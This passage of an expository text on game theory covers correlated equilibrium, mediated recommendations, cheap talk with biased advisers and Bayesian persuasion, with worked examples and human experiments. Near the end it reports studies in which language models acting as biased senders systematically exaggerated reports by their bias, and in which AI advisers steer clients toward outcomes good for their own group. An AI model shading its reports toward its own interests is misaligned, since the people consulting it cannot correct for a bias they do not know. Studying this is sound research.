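Σ *μ*(*a*, *b*) × [*u*(*a*, *b*) − *u*(*a*′, *b*)] ≥ 0.

Here *μ*(*a*, *b*) is the probability that the lottery picks *a* for her and *b* for Colin, *u* is her payoff, and the sum runs over all of Colin's actions. A Nash equilibrium is the special case in which the mediator draws each player's recommendation independently.

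In Chicken, the condition consists of four inequalities. Let *x* be the probability that the lottery sends only Rowena straight, *y* that it sends only Colin straight, *z* that it has both swerve, and *w* that it sends both straight. When Rowena hears "straight", obeying gains her 2 if Colin swerves and loses her 3 if he doesn't, so the condition requires 2*x* ≥ 3*w*. When she hears "swerve", obeying gains her 3 if Colin goes straight and loses her 2 if he swerves, so it requires 3*y* ≥ 2*z*. By the same reasoning, Colin's inequalities are 2*y* ≥ 3*w* and 3*x* ≥ 2*z*.

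These inequalities limit how often the mediator can recommend that both players swerve, which pays 7 each. The best lottery that treats the players equally has both swerve with probability 3/7 and sends each of them straight alone with probability 2/7. It pays each player 6 3/7 on average, and a player told to swerve is indifferent between obeying and going straight. However, advice that players are willing to follow isn't always good for them. Another lottery satisfies all four inequalities but sends both players straight a quarter of the time and pays each only 4.5 on average.

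### What the players have to trust

Rowena's calculation assumed that Colin obeys. Suppose that when he hears "swerve", he swerves only with probability *r*. If Rowena has heard "straight", obeying is worth 9*r* to her and swerving is worth 7*r* + 3(1 − *r*), or 3 + 4*r*. She should obey only if *r* is at least 3/5, so a player told to go straight has to be at least 60% sure that the other will swerve.

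Doubt about Colin's obedience has a different effect when Rowena hears "swerve". She should then obey unless Colin is more than 60% likely to swerve too. If he obeys both instructions at the same rate, whatever it is, he swerves half the time, so she should still obey. She does better by going straight only if Colin is timid, meaning that he swerves when told to but often also swerves when told to go straight. This requires him to obey "swerve" over 20 percentage points more often than he obeys "straight".

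The players also have to believe that the mediator uses the lottery it announced. Even a mediator who wanted the best for both players could announce the three-way lottery and then tell both to swerve every time. If they believed the announcement, they would obey and get 7 each instead of 6 1/3. But the trick fails if the players are suspicious enough. If Rowena thinks there is a 1/7 chance that the mediator does this, then when she hears "swerve", the probability that Colin has heard it too is (6/7 × 1/3 + 1/7) / (6/7 × 2/3 + 1/7) = 3/5, which leaves her indifferent between swerving and going straight. If she thinks the chance is higher than 1/7, she should go straight.

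A mediator who favours Colin can hurt Rowena without giving her a reason to disobey. Such a mediator could tell her to swerve and him to go straight every time. She would still be right to obey, because swerving gives her 3 and going straight would give her 0, but her average would fall from 6 1/3 to 3. Her only clue would be how often she is told to swerve. Under the announced lottery, the chance of hearing "swerve" ten times in a row is less than 2%.

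The mediator must also keep each recommendation private. If Rowena learns that both players have heard "swerve", she will go straight and take the 9. (Players who would trust nobody with this job can, in principle, replace the mediator with a cryptographic protocol that they run themselves.)

All these calculations assume that Rowena and Colin assign the same probabilities to the mediator's draw. Aumann argued in 1987 that rational players with a common prior will play a correlated equilibrium even without a mediator. Faruk Gul objected in 1998 that the argument depends heavily on the common prior, which is hard to justify. According to Duffy and Feltovich, his objection was that a theory should explain how players came to share a prior by modelling some earlier stage of the game.

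Roger Myerson's account of the mediator includes such a stage. The mediator announces the lottery to everyone, draws from it, and then privately tells each player what to do. The players agree on the probabilities because they heard the same announcement. This answers Gul only if the players believe the announcement, so the puzzle about priors becomes a practical question about the mediator's honesty.

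Players might also come to share expectations by learning from repeated play, but the evidence is mixed. In *On the empirical relevance of correlated equilibrium*, Friedman, Rabanal and colleagues (2021) found that players without a mediator came close to an efficient correlated equilibrium in one game. In Chicken, however, they either colluded or settled near an equilibrium in which one player always gave way.

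### Whether people follow the recommendations

Duffy and Feltovich tested the theory on 192 people, mostly undergraduates at the University of Pittsburgh. Each person played Chicken with the payoffs above for 40 rounds against changing opponents, with recommendations in 20 of the rounds. The experimenters assigned a quarter of the participants to each of four lotteries. They announced the lottery publicly and told the players that following its recommendations was optional.

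The "good" lottery is the three-way one worked through above, and the "Nash" lottery is the coin toss over who swerves. The "bad" lottery tells both players to go straight 20% of the time. It satisfies the obedience inequalities, but each player would get more in the mixed equilibrium. The "very good" lottery tells both players to swerve 80% of the time. It would give the highest payoffs if everyone obeyed, but it is not a correlated equilibrium because a player told to swerve expects about 6.6 from obeying and 8 from going straight.

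Raw rates of obedience are misleading because players who ignore the mediator will still match some of its recommendations by chance. Duffy and Feltovich therefore calculated how often this would happen if players used the mixed equilibrium.

| Lottery | Payoff if all obey | Recommendations followed | Matched by chance | Actual average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 6.33 | 73.3% | 53.1% | 5.44 |
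| Nash | 6.00 | 67.2% | 50.0% | 5.65 |
| Bad | 4.80 | 54.1% | 48.3% | 5.18 |
| Very good | 6.80 | 59.9% | 58.0% | 5.35 |

People obeyed the very good lottery more often than the bad one, but only because it mostly recommended swerving, which people tend to do anyway. For the very good lottery, obedience exceeded the benchmark by two percentage points, compared with 20 for the good lottery and 17 for the Nash lottery. People were evidently not following advice just to please the experimenters or because it offered a high payoff. The statistical support is weaker than the 192 participants might suggest, because players in the same session affect each other and each lottery had only four sessions. The test for whether obedience exceeded the benchmark therefore could not give a *p*-value below 1/16.

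The 60% threshold explains much of this pattern. With the good lottery, people who heard "swerve" obeyed 73% of the time, so a player who heard "straight" could expect to earn about 6.6 on average by obeying and 5.9 by swerving. With the bad lottery, a player who heard "straight" faced an opponent who swerved about 59.5% of the time, which made the two actions almost equally good. Duffy and Feltovich found no clear link between following that recommendation and earning more. In the last five rounds with the very good lottery, people who heard "swerve" obeyed only 54% of the time, and those who heard "straight" obeyed 23% of the time, although there were only about two dozen such recommendations.

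The bad lottery would also have paid each player less (4.8) than they would have earned if they had all ignored the mediator (5.4). Everyone ignoring the mediator is always an equilibrium, just as babbling is in games with talk, so a player who noticed the difference had little reason to expect the others to obey.

Players who obeyed the good lottery more often had higher earnings, but the group as a whole gained almost nothing from it. Players averaged 5.44, compared with 5.39 in the rounds without recommendations and the 6.33 they would have averaged if everyone had obeyed. Full obedience to the Nash lottery would have paid less than full obedience to the good lottery, but players actually earned slightly more under the Nash lottery. The differences in payoffs between the four lotteries were not statistically significant.

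### Why they disobey

People may disobey a recommendation because they doubt that the other player will obey, or because they care what the other player gets. In *Recommended Play and Correlated Equilibria*, Cason and Sharma (2007) used robots to tell these explanations apart. In their version of Chicken, people who played one another followed roughly 80% of recommendations but were reluctant to follow some of them. When people played against robots that always obeyed, they played the correlated equilibrium.

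Cason and Sharma added a treatment in which people received the robots' earnings, because a player might care less about a robot's payoff than a person's. The players still followed the recommendations. Cason and Sharma concluded that the obstacle was a lack of mutual knowledge of conjectures. Each player was willing to follow the recommendation but was unsure what the other expected. Aumann and Brandenburger needed the same mutual knowledge for Nash equilibrium.

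Aldama, Draganoff and Pahwa (2025) did not find the same effect in a later online experiment, *An experiment in the role of identity in fostering coordination*, in which 838 people played a similar game once. Players who chose the aggressive action, Hawk, earned 50 against the cautious action, Dove, and nothing against another Hawk. Those who chose Dove earned 40 against Dove and 10 against Hawk. Participants followed about three quarters of the recommendations, and this rate barely changed when they knew their opponent was a computer that would always follow its recommendation. Nor did the rate depend on whether a human opponent shared their taste in paintings, which the researchers had used to sort people into groups.

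Participants told to play Hawk against the computer earned 50 by obeying and 40 by disobeying, because the computer was certain to play Dove. Yet only about half obeyed. Aldama and colleagues can't rule out that some participants misunderstood the rules or didn't believe that the computer would comply. If so, a sentence in the instructions isn't enough to remove doubt about an opponent, and the result conflicts less with Cason and Sharma's than it seems to.

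Across the whole experiment, people followed Dove recommendations about 20 percentage points more often than Hawk ones. This timidity weakens the case for obeying a Dove recommendation, because some opponents who are told to play Hawk play Dove instead. Among participants who knew nothing about their opponent, 82% obeyed "Dove" and 61% obeyed "Hawk". Someone in that group who heard "Dove" therefore faced an opponent who played Dove about 59% of the time, and would have expected 27.8 points from obeying and 29.6 from playing Hawk. Many of those who obeyed "Dove" would have done better to defy the mediator.

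Fairness can also matter, though it did not explain Cason and Sharma's results. Anbarcı, Feltovich and Gürdal (2018), in *Payoff inequity reduces the effectiveness of correlated–equilibrium recommendations*, studied six games in which a fair lottery decides which of two players gets the larger share. In one game, the favoured player gets 13 and the other gets 1 if both obey, but both get nothing if the unfavoured player refuses. Obeying is better for anyone who cares only about their own payoff. But people were more likely to reject the unfavourable recommendation when the gap between the payoffs was larger or when they gave up less by refusing.

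Doubt about the other player is an unlikely explanation here, because favoured players almost always obeyed. Some of the players who weren't favoured seem to have knowingly given up a small payoff to avoid an unequal outcome. The lottery gave both players the same chance of being favoured, but that evidently did not satisfy everyone once they knew the result. Anbarcı and colleagues quote the economist Thomas Schelling, who said that the white line down the middle of a road is a mediator too. Schelling thought the line could stray well towards one side before the drivers on that side gained anything by ignoring it. In these experiments, some players ignored the recommendation even though they had nothing to gain by doing so.

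A designer who expects imperfect obedience can relax the obedience condition. Zhao, Jain and Subramanian (2026), in *Correlated Quantal Response Equilibrium*, replace the zero in the obedience inequality with a small allowance, so that players may take an action slightly worse than their best one. They choose the most evenly spread distribution that meets the relaxed condition. In the very good lottery, for example, the "swerve" recommendation falls short of obedience by 0.8 × 2 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.3 points, so the allowance would have to be at least 1.3.

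The relaxed version described human play in twelve published games better than a standard model in which players make mistakes independently of one another. Zhao and colleagues also tested it on over 200,000 decisions by GPT-5 models, and it again fit better overall. However, they fit the allowances to play they had already observed, so a designer who wants to know in advance whether people will follow a new lottery would still have to estimate how much disobedience to expect.

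### People as designers

In the experiments so far, people received recommendations and chose whether to follow them. Anufriev and colleagues instead asked participants to design the recommendations. Each participant chose the probabilities of a lottery over recommendations, and two simulated players, programmed to be perfectly rational, decided whether to follow them. Participants earned money only if the simulated players accepted every recommendation, and they earned more when the worse-off player did better. The best design was therefore an efficient and fair correlated equilibrium. In the 2023 version of the paper, Anufriev and colleagues report a sample of 100 undergraduates at the University of California, Irvine, who had five attempts at each of five games.

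In the battle of the sexes, 79% of recommenders found the best lottery, a coin toss between the two equilibria. In matching pennies, a zero-sum game, 73% found the best lottery. In two versions of Chicken, only 18% and 30% did, though over 90% found some lottery that the simulated players would obey. The recommenders tended to be too careful, and recommended mutual swerving less often than they could have.

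In the prisoner's dilemma, only 37% of participants found the best lottery, which is to tell both players to defect, even though it is the simplest of the five. Many kept recommending cooperation to players who would never accept it. They lost money by doing this, and they could not have been acting out of kindness to the players, because the players were software. A mediator who has no stake in a game and wants to help can still give advice that no rational player would follow.

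### A mediator that plays for you

Recommendations cannot bring about cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma, whatever lottery the mediator uses to choose them. Suppose each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. A player who is told to cooperate gains 1 by defecting, whatever the other player does, so the obedience inequality can hold only if the mediator never recommends cooperation.

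An adviser with many clients may recommend cooperation even when each client would do better by defecting. Shaki, Hartman and colleagues (2026), in *Who Is Really Playing?*, model AI systems that each advise a large share of the population and try to maximise their own clients' total payoff. In their example, each player loses 2 if both cooperate and 4 if both defect. If only one cooperates, that player loses 5 and the defector loses nothing. One system advises 90% of the players and another advises the remaining 10%. The larger system's clients mostly meet each other, so it tells them to cooperate, and they lose 2.3 on average. The smaller system tells its clients to defect, and they lose 0.4 on average.

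The example in Shaki and colleagues depends on their assumption that clients do as they are told. Any one client of the larger system could cut their expected loss from 2.3 to 0.4 by defecting, so clients who checked the system's advice would not follow it, even though it is good for them as a group. The system is also not neutral between players, because it ignores what happens to the other system's clients.

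A mediator can avoid the problem if players let it act for them. Monderer and Tennenholtz (2006) study mediators that can ask players for the right to play on their behalf and that always follow a rule fixed beforehand. Such a mediator can't force anyone to take part, and a player who declines plays the game directly.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the mediator can use the following rule. If both players delegate, it cooperates for both. If only one delegates, it defects for that player. With the payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0 above, Rowena gets:

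| | Colin delegates | Colin cooperates | Colin defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rowena delegates** | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| **Rowena cooperates** | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| **Rowena defects** | 1 | 3 | 1 |

Whatever Colin does, delegating is at least as good for Rowena as any other choice, and it is strictly better if he delegates too. In Chicken, she had to be 60% sure of Colin before she could follow an aggressive recommendation. Here she can delegate without any opinion about him, because the mediator protects her if he stays out. Cooperation still isn't certain. If both players refuse to delegate and defect, neither gains by changing strategy alone, so the bad outcome is still an equilibrium.

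In return, Rowena has to trust the mediator more. If it broke its rule by cooperating for her while Colin defected, she would get nothing, although she could have guaranteed herself 1 by defecting. A dishonest adviser couldn't force her below 1, because she would still choose her own move.

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, show that the same construction works in any game where some outcome is better for everyone than a Nash equilibrium. If everyone delegates, the mediator plays the strategies that produce the better outcome. Otherwise, it plays the equilibrium strategies for those who delegated. The researchers tested delegation on six language models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and the older GPT-4o, in the prisoner's dilemma and three other games with a similar conflict. They told each model to maximise its own points. Before each game, every player proposed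 a rule for the mediator, and the players voted on the proposals. They then decided whether to delegate to a mediator that used the winning rule.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the models averaged 1.10 points without a mediator, close to the 1 they would get if everyone defected. With a mediator they averaged 1.83, close to the 2 they would get if everyone cooperated. Across all four games, the models got about 70% of the way from universal defection to universal cooperation with mediation, compared with 7% without it. In the prisoner's dilemma and a game about investing with a partner, 80–89% of the proposed rules made it an equilibrium for everyone to delegate.

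Most of the shortfall came from players that did not use the mediator. GPT-4o and the small model Qwen3-30B often failed to delegate. GPT-4o sometimes recognised that delegating was its best action but chose at random to "stay unpredictable". It averaged 1.31 in the prisoner's dilemma, while Claude averaged 2.08. An average above 2 is possible only if some opponents cooperated while Claude's side defected. When Tewolde and colleagues simulated a population in which the more successful models gradually replaced the others, the average rose to 2.00.

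These models did worse than the students in Pittsburgh without help and much better with it, but their mediator was also easier to trust. Every player could read the mediator's rule before deciding, and the experimenters' software carried it out. The models had to judge whether the rule was good, but they had no reason to doubt that the mediator would follow it.

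## Advice from an informed party with its own interests

The mediators discussed so far knew no more about the world than the players did. People usually consult a broker or a doctor because the adviser knows something they don't, and the adviser often has a stake in what they do next. Wang, Spezio and Camerer (2009), in *Pinocchio's Pupil*, describe an analyst at the bank Merrill Lynch who rated shares from 1 (buy) to 5 (sell). According to a regulator's complaint, the analyst gave no internet share a 4 or a 5 between 1999 and 2001, when the bank was seeking business from some of the companies being rated.

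These ratings were cheap talk, like the hunters' promises, but they were about a fact rather than a plan. A client who took them literally would have bought too much, but one who understood the analyst's incentives could still have learned something, because a 3 from this analyst was bad news. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) gives the standard model of how much such a client can learn.

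### Why honest advice becomes vague

In the most widely used version of the model, the state of the world is a number ω, equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The sender sees ω and sends a message, and the receiver then chooses an action *a*, which is a number. The receiver loses (*a* − ω)², so the receiver's best action matches the state. The sender loses (*a* − ω − *b*)², so the sender wants an action higher than the state by *b*, the bias. Both know *b*. If a share is worth 0.50 and the bias is 0.12, the client's best action is 0.50, but the analyst wants the client to choose 0.62.

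Full honesty is not an equilibrium when the analyst has any bias above zero. If the client believed every report, an analyst with a bias of 0.12 who sees 0.50 could report 0.62 and get their ideal action. The client can't fix this by subtracting 0.12 from every report, because the analyst would then report 0.74. The same problem arises with any code that lets the client work out the state exactly, because an analyst who sees 0.50 can send the message that belongs to 0.62.

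Vague messages can remain credible because they make small exaggerations impossible. Suppose the analyst says only "low" or "high", and the client responds to "high" with a higher action. The analyst prefers whichever action is closer to ω + *b*, so the analyst says "high" when ω is above some cut-off *t* and "low" when it is below. Each message then covers an interval of states, and the client's best response is the midpoint of that interval.

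To find the cut-off, let the lower interval have length ℓ₁ and the upper one ℓ₂. The client's two actions are *t* − ℓ₁/2 and *t* + ℓ₂/2, and the point halfway between them is *t* + (ℓ₂ − ℓ₁)/4. An analyst who sees exactly *t* must be indifferent between the messages, so the analyst's ideal action, *t* + *b*, must be this halfway point. It follows that

ℓ₂ = ℓ₁ + 4*b*.

When there are more than two intervals, each is also 4*b* longer than the one below it, so the client learns less from a high claim than from a low one.

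With *N* intervals, the lengths add up to *N*ℓ₁ + 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b*, which must equal 1. The first interval has a positive length only if

2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* < 1,

and this is the condition for an equilibrium with *N* intervals to exist.

When *b* = 0.12, the left side is 0.48 for two intervals and 1.44 for three, so two is the maximum. The lower interval has length (1 − 0.48)/2 = 0.26. The client chooses 0.13 after "low" and 0.63 after "high". An analyst who sees 0.26 would like the client to choose 0.38, which is equally far from 0.13 and 0.63. When *b* = 0.04, the left side is 0.96 for four intervals and 1.6 for five, so four is the maximum. Their lengths are 0.01, 0.17, 0.33 and 0.49.

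| Bias | Most intervals possible | Cut-offs | Receiver's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.023, 0.086, 0.189, 0.331, 0.514, 0.737 | 0.0033 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.01, 0.18, 0.51 | 0.0132 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.013, 0.347 | 0.0263 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.26 | 0.0352 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | none | 0.0833 |

The loss is an average squared error, so its square root gives a typical error. That error is about 0.11 when the bias is 0.04, almost three times the bias. It rises to 0.19 at a bias of 0.12, and to 0.29 once the bias reaches 0.25 and the receiver learns nothing.

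The vagueness hurts the sender too. In any of these equilibria, the sender's expected loss is the receiver's loss plus *b*². At a bias of 0.12, this is 0.0496, compared with 0.0144 if the receiver always knew the state. Before seeing the state, the sender would gladly accept a device that forced every report to be true. Without one, the receiver has good reason to doubt precise claims, which leaves both worse off.

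Crawford and Sobel proved that equilibria take this interval form under much more general assumptions about payoffs and probabilities. Their theorem is correct, but their existence proof contained some incorrect statements, which Kono and Kandori repaired in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)* (2021).

### Several equilibria and no dictionary

The condition for *N* intervals always holds when *N* = 1, which gives the babbling equilibrium, in which the client ignores the analyst and chooses 0.5. Every number of intervals up to the maximum gives an equilibrium, so a bias of 0.04 allows four. Before the analyst learns the state, both sides prefer the most informative equilibrium, and Crawford and Sobel argued that players would settle on it for that reason.

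Blume, Lai and Lim (2017), in a survey that shares its title with Crawford and Sobel's paper, point out that players may not find the right words for the sender's message. With a bias of 0.04, a sender in the top interval could say "the state is between 0.51 and 1", but few people talk like that. All senders in the interval might instead say "the state is 1", which is false for almost all of them. A receiver who knows this code would choose 0.755, as after the more precise statement, but one who took the words literally would choose 1. The receiver therefore has to know both the sender's bias and how the sender uses language.

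Farrell proposed a test that rules out some babbling. Suppose the sender makes an unexpected claim about the state, and the senders who would gain from being believed are exactly those for whom the claim is true. The receiver should then believe it, for much the same reason Roberto should believe Susan about the restaurant. An equilibrium fails the test if some sender could upset it with such a claim. The test works well when interests agree, but in some games where interests conflict, every equilibrium fails it.

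### Advisers who always want the same thing

Crawford and Sobel's sender wants a higher action when the state is higher, so the sender's interests partly align with the receiver's. Other senders want the same thing whatever the truth is. If a customer can only buy or not buy, a salesman will say whatever makes a sale most likely, and the customer learns nothing from him. But *Cheap Talk with Transparent Motives* (Lipnowski and Ravid, 2020) shows that a receiver with more than two options can learn something useful from such a sender.

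In one of their examples, a think tank advises a lawmaker, who can pass reform 1, pass reform 2 or keep the status quo. Suppose, for illustration, that exactly one reform is good and that each is equally likely to be the good one. The lawmaker gains 1 from passing the good reform, loses 3 from passing the bad one and gets 0 from the status quo, so should pass a reform only if at least 75% sure that it is good. The think tank gets 2 from reform 2, 1 from reform 1 and 0 from the status quo, whichever reform is good.

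Without advice, the lawmaker keeps the status quo, and both the lawmaker and the think tank get 0. Honest advice would help them both, but if the lawmaker trusted the think tank's advice, the think tank would always recommend reform 2. Suppose the think tank recommends reform 2 whenever reform 2 is good, and also a third of the time when reform 1 is good. A lawmaker who hears "reform 2" is then 1/(1 + 1/3) = 75% sure that it is good, and is indifferent between passing it and doing nothing.

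If the lawmaker tosses a coin in that case, recommending reform 2 is worth 1 on average to the think tank. Recommending reform 1 is also worth 1, because the lawmaker hears that advice only when it is true and always follows it. The two payoffs are equal, so the think tank is willing to mix its messages in these proportions. It gets 1 instead of 0, and the lawmaker gets 1/3 on average instead of 0.

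Lipnowski and Ravid's main observation is that a sender of this kind gains credibility by "degrading self-serving information". The think tank makes its favourite recommendation unreliable enough that it has nothing to gain by overusing it. This also gives a way to work out the most that such a sender can achieve. If the sender could disclose information so that even the least favourable message brought in a certain amount, then it can get that amount through talk alone, by garbling the better messages until they are worth no more. (A think tank that could bind itself to a disclosure rule in advance could do better, and get 1.5 in this example.)

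The arrangement is fragile because it depends on what the lawmaker does when indifferent. If the lawmaker always passed a reform at 75% confidence, the think tank would always recommend reform 2, and the lawmaker would have to ignore its advice.

### How hard it is to find the best equilibrium

Small examples like these can be solved by hand. In *Algorithmic Cheap Talk*, Babichenko, Talgam-Cohen and colleagues (2023) studied games with many states and many actions. Finding one equilibrium is easy, because babbling is always an equilibrium. Finding the sender's best equilibrium is NP-hard, so a fast method for it would also solve a large family of notoriously difficult problems quickly. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists.

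Getting within a small fixed distance of the sender's best payoff is NP-hard as well, although the distance in the proof is only about one part in 114,000 of the payoff range. It is also NP-hard to tell whether any equilibrium gives the sender more than babbling does, and the same is true for the receiver.

The proof turns a logic puzzle into an advice problem. The puzzle is to assign "true" or "false" to as many variables as possible without breaking any of a list of rules. In the advice problem, the sender earns a point in a variable's states by sending one message in all of them and in no others. But each rule also has its own state, and the sender suffers a heavy loss unless it sends the same message there as in some of the variables' states. The sender can't use the same state for both purposes, so it must solve the puzzle to do as well as possible.

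These results concern the worst case, and Babichenko and colleagues also identify easier cases. A computer can find the sender's best equilibrium quickly if the number of states is small and fixed, or if the sender wants the same thing in every state, as the think tank did. The problem is also easy when the receiver has only two actions. The sender recommends the action it prefers in each state. If the receiver does best by following these recommendations, this is the sender's best equilibrium. Otherwise, the sender can do no better than babbling. It was an open question whether the problem is still easy with three actions.

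A listener can use the two-action result to check whether advice is worth following. Suppose an investment is equally likely to be good, middling or bad, and a client who buys it gains 3, loses 1 or loses 4, respectively. The broker earns a commission but fears a lawsuit if the investment is bad, so the broker wants a sale only if it is good or middling. A client who hears "buy" expects to gain (3 − 1)/2 = 1 and should follow the advice, even though half of the investments the broker recommends lose money. If the middling investment also lost 4, a client who followed the advice would lose 1/2 on average, so the client should ignore it. The client needs to know when the broker would want a sale, but doesn't need to trust the broker's character.

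### People reveal more than the theory allows

Laboratory experiments support part of Crawford and Sobel's theory. Blume and colleagues report that the first test, by Dickhaut, McCabe and Mukherji, used four states and found that senders revealed less, and receivers earned less, as the bias grew. Later experiments found the same trend. But senders tend to reveal more than any equilibrium predicts, and receivers tend to trust them more than they should.

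Cai and Wang (2006) used the states 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 and let the sender name any set of them. They focused on a bias so large that babbling is the only equilibrium. Senders were still more truthful, and receivers more trusting, than they would be in equilibrium. The most common message was "9", the highest available, but the messages overall still carried information.

Cai and Wang explain this with the level-k model, which Ellingsen and Östling applied to the stag hunt. In their version, the simplest sender tells the truth and the simplest receiver believes it. The next sender exaggerates to exploit that belief, the next receiver discounts the exaggeration, and so on. About 75% of participants behaved consistently enough to be placed at one of these levels or in a "sophisticated" group who responded correctly to how others actually played. Few were at the lowest level. Most of the senders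 who could be placed were one or two levels above it, and the receivers were often more sophisticated. Average earnings stayed close to the equilibrium prediction because truthful senders often faced receivers who doubted them.

Wang and colleagues ran a similar game with states, messages and actions from 1 to 5 and a bias of 0, 1 or 2. With no bias, senders almost always told the truth and receivers believed them. With a bias, senders exaggerated, much as the Merrill Lynch analyst did. They reported "1" in only 8% of 208 rounds, although each state was equally likely. Their messages were still more informative than the theory predicts, even when the bias was 2 and the receiver should, in theory, have ignored them and chosen 3.

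The researchers also tracked the senders' eyes. Senders looked too much at the payoffs for the true state, and their pupils widened more when they told bigger lies, which could be a sign of guilt or mental effort. Using the messages and eye data together, Wang and colleagues estimated that receivers could have earned 16–21% more than they did. Ordinary listeners don't have eye-trackers, but the result shows that senders may reveal information beyond what they put in their messages.

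In a market experiment by Forsythe, Lundholm and Rietz, which Blume and colleagues also describe, sellers knew the quality of an asset and could make any claim about it. These claims increased trade, mostly because buyers often believed inflated ones and bid more than the asset was worth. In theory, buyers should have been too suspicious for any trade to take place.

People might tell the truth because they dislike lying or because they expect honesty to benefit them. Lafky, Lai and Lim (2022), in *Preferences vs. Strategic Thinking*, tried to separate these motives with 240 students in Hong Kong, 160 of whom played in two-person teams. Teammates had to explain to each other what they expected their opponents to do. In the main game, a sender saw a colour, blue or green, and the receiver did best by guessing the colour if confident and taking a safe payoff otherwise. No information should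 pass in equilibrium, but some did. The great majority of truthful messages were best responses to what the senders believed about the receivers, although those beliefs were often wrong.

Each student also did a task with no other player, reporting the lower of two dice rolls and earning more for higher reports. Honesty in that task poorly predicted honesty in the game. Lafky and colleagues also found no sign that concern for the other side's earnings influenced what people said. A receiver who trusts a sender for seeming honest may therefore be relying on the wrong evidence, at least in games like this one. Truthful senders may start exaggerating when they learn that receivers believe them.

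*Cheap Talk Games* reports that participants in Taiwan also revealed too much in the five-state game, but came closer to equilibrium in a simpler version with three states. This fits the idea that limited reasoning is part of the cause. *Numeric vs natural language messages in experimental cheap talk games* tested whether people exaggerate only because experimenters make them choose from a list of numbers. People who could write freely still exaggerated and revealed too much. Free text made outcomes more efficient, but senders gained more from it than receivers did.

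A second opinion can help in theory. Blume and colleagues describe work by Marco Battaglini on a receiver who consults two biased experts about a question with two dimensions. Each expert usually shares the receiver's interests on some dimension, so the receiver can rely on each for a different part of the answer. In experiments, this worked fairly well when those dimensions were obvious and poorly when participants had to work them out.

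A second opinion is less dependable when the issue has only one dimension and the experts' biases are secret. Minozzi and Woon (2016), in *Competition, preference uncertainty, and jamming*, found that two competing senders exaggerated more and more, until communication began to break down.

### Language models as biased advisers

Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful AI Advisors*, put eight language models in the role of Crawford and Sobel's sender. They told each model the state, the bias and both sides' payoffs, and asked for a single message. They tested zero bias and the four positive biases up to 0.12 in the table above, with 200 states for each combination of model, bias and prompt. Some prompts stressed honesty, some told the model to maximise its own payoff, and some did neither. Including some additional tests, they collected 39,569 responses.

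Software played the receiver and estimated the state from each message. The researchers measured how informative the messages were on a scale from 0 (babbling) to 1 (full disclosure). The averages below exclude Llama-3.3-70B, which broke the format rules in 16.4% of its responses.

| Bias | Most informative equilibrium | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 0.996 |
| 0.01 | 0.529 | 0.960 |
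| 0.04 | 0.327 | 0.907 |
| 0.08 | 0.221 | 0.852 |
| 0.12 | 0.183 | 0.815 |

The models revealed almost all their information, but they were not strictly honest. They typically reported the state plus their bias, so a model that saw 0.50 with a bias of 0.12 would report 0.62. At a bias of 0.01, 99.5% of the reports were within 0.002 of the state plus the bias. Whether the prompt stressed honesty or payoffs made almost no difference.

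A receiver who knows that the sender reports the true state plus its bias *b* can subtract the bias and recover the state. Even a receiver who took the report literally would lose at most *b*², or 0.0144 at a bias of 0.12, which is less than half the loss in the best equilibrium. But this way of reporting is not an equilibrium, because a sender who expects the receiver to subtract the bias should add it twice.

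In another test, the researchers told the models how many intervals the most informative equilibrium has. The four models built for step-by-step reasoning (GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi-K3) named a correct interval in 20–99% of their messages, depending on the model and the bias. The other four almost never did. The reasoning models might have worked out the intervals or remembered a textbook formula. When the researchers gave an impossibly high number of intervals, only Gemini 3.5 Flash regularly corrected it, in 9–35% of its messages.

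None of the models used the equilibrium strategy without this hint, but they had no reason to. The software receiver had learned from each model's messages paired with the true states, so it already corrected for the exaggeration. Against such a receiver, a sender that reveals the state loses *b*², and one that reports only an interval loses more. The hint made the models' own results worse in 29 of 32 cases. Hasani Balyani and colleagues therefore draw no conclusion about what the models would do if vagueness benefited them. Most people who consult an AI system don't know its bias, so they can't correct for it as this receiver did.

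## Committing in advance to a rule for disclosing information

Crawford and Sobel's analyst would be better off without the freedom to exaggerate, because clients who know about it discount everything the analyst tells them. In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) study a sender who can give up that freedom by committing to a disclosure rule, which fixes in advance what the sender will say in each situation. The rule may involve chance, and it need not be honest. Even if the sender chooses the rule purely for its own benefit, a rational receiver who knows this may still do what the sender wants.

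The game runs in four steps:

1. The sender chooses a disclosure rule, and the receiver sees it.
2. Chance settles the state of the world.
3. The rule produces a message, which reaches the receiver unaltered.
4. The receiver updates their beliefs and acts.

Both sides start with the same prior, and the receiver updates it by Bayes' rule, which is why the model is called Bayesian persuasion. In cheap talk, the sender commits to no rule and picks a message after learning the state. With commitment, the sender need not know the state. In Kamenica and Gentzkow's main example, a prosecutor decides which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to run, and must then report whatever they show. Because the rule is public, it fixes what each message means, so an informative rule cannot lead to babbling, where messages are treated as meaningless.

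### A letter of recommendation

Dughmi's *Algorithmic Information Structure Design* adapts the example to an academic adviser who writes letters for graduating students. One student in three is excellent and the rest are weak. An employer gains 1 by hiring an excellent student, loses 1 by hiring a weak one and gets 0 by not hiring. The adviser gets 1 whenever the employer hires, whether the student is excellent or weak.

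Without letters, hiring a student is worth 1/3 − 2/3 = −1/3 on average to the employer, so the employer hires nobody and both sides get 0. If the adviser commits to full honesty, the employer hires only the third of students who are excellent, and the adviser averages 1/3 per student.

The adviser can do better by committing to recommend every excellent student and half of the weak ones, chosen by tossing a coin. Out of 300 students, 100 excellent and 100 weak ones then get a recommendation. An employer who reads "hire" is 100/200 = 1/2 sure that the student is excellent, and expects 1/2 − 1/2 = 0 from hiring, the same as from not hiring. If the employer follows the advice when indifferent, the adviser averages 2/3. (An adviser who would rather not rely on that can recommend slightly fewer than half of the weak students and get just under 2/3.)

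| Weak students recommended | Employer's posterior after "hire" | Adviser's payoff | Employer's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
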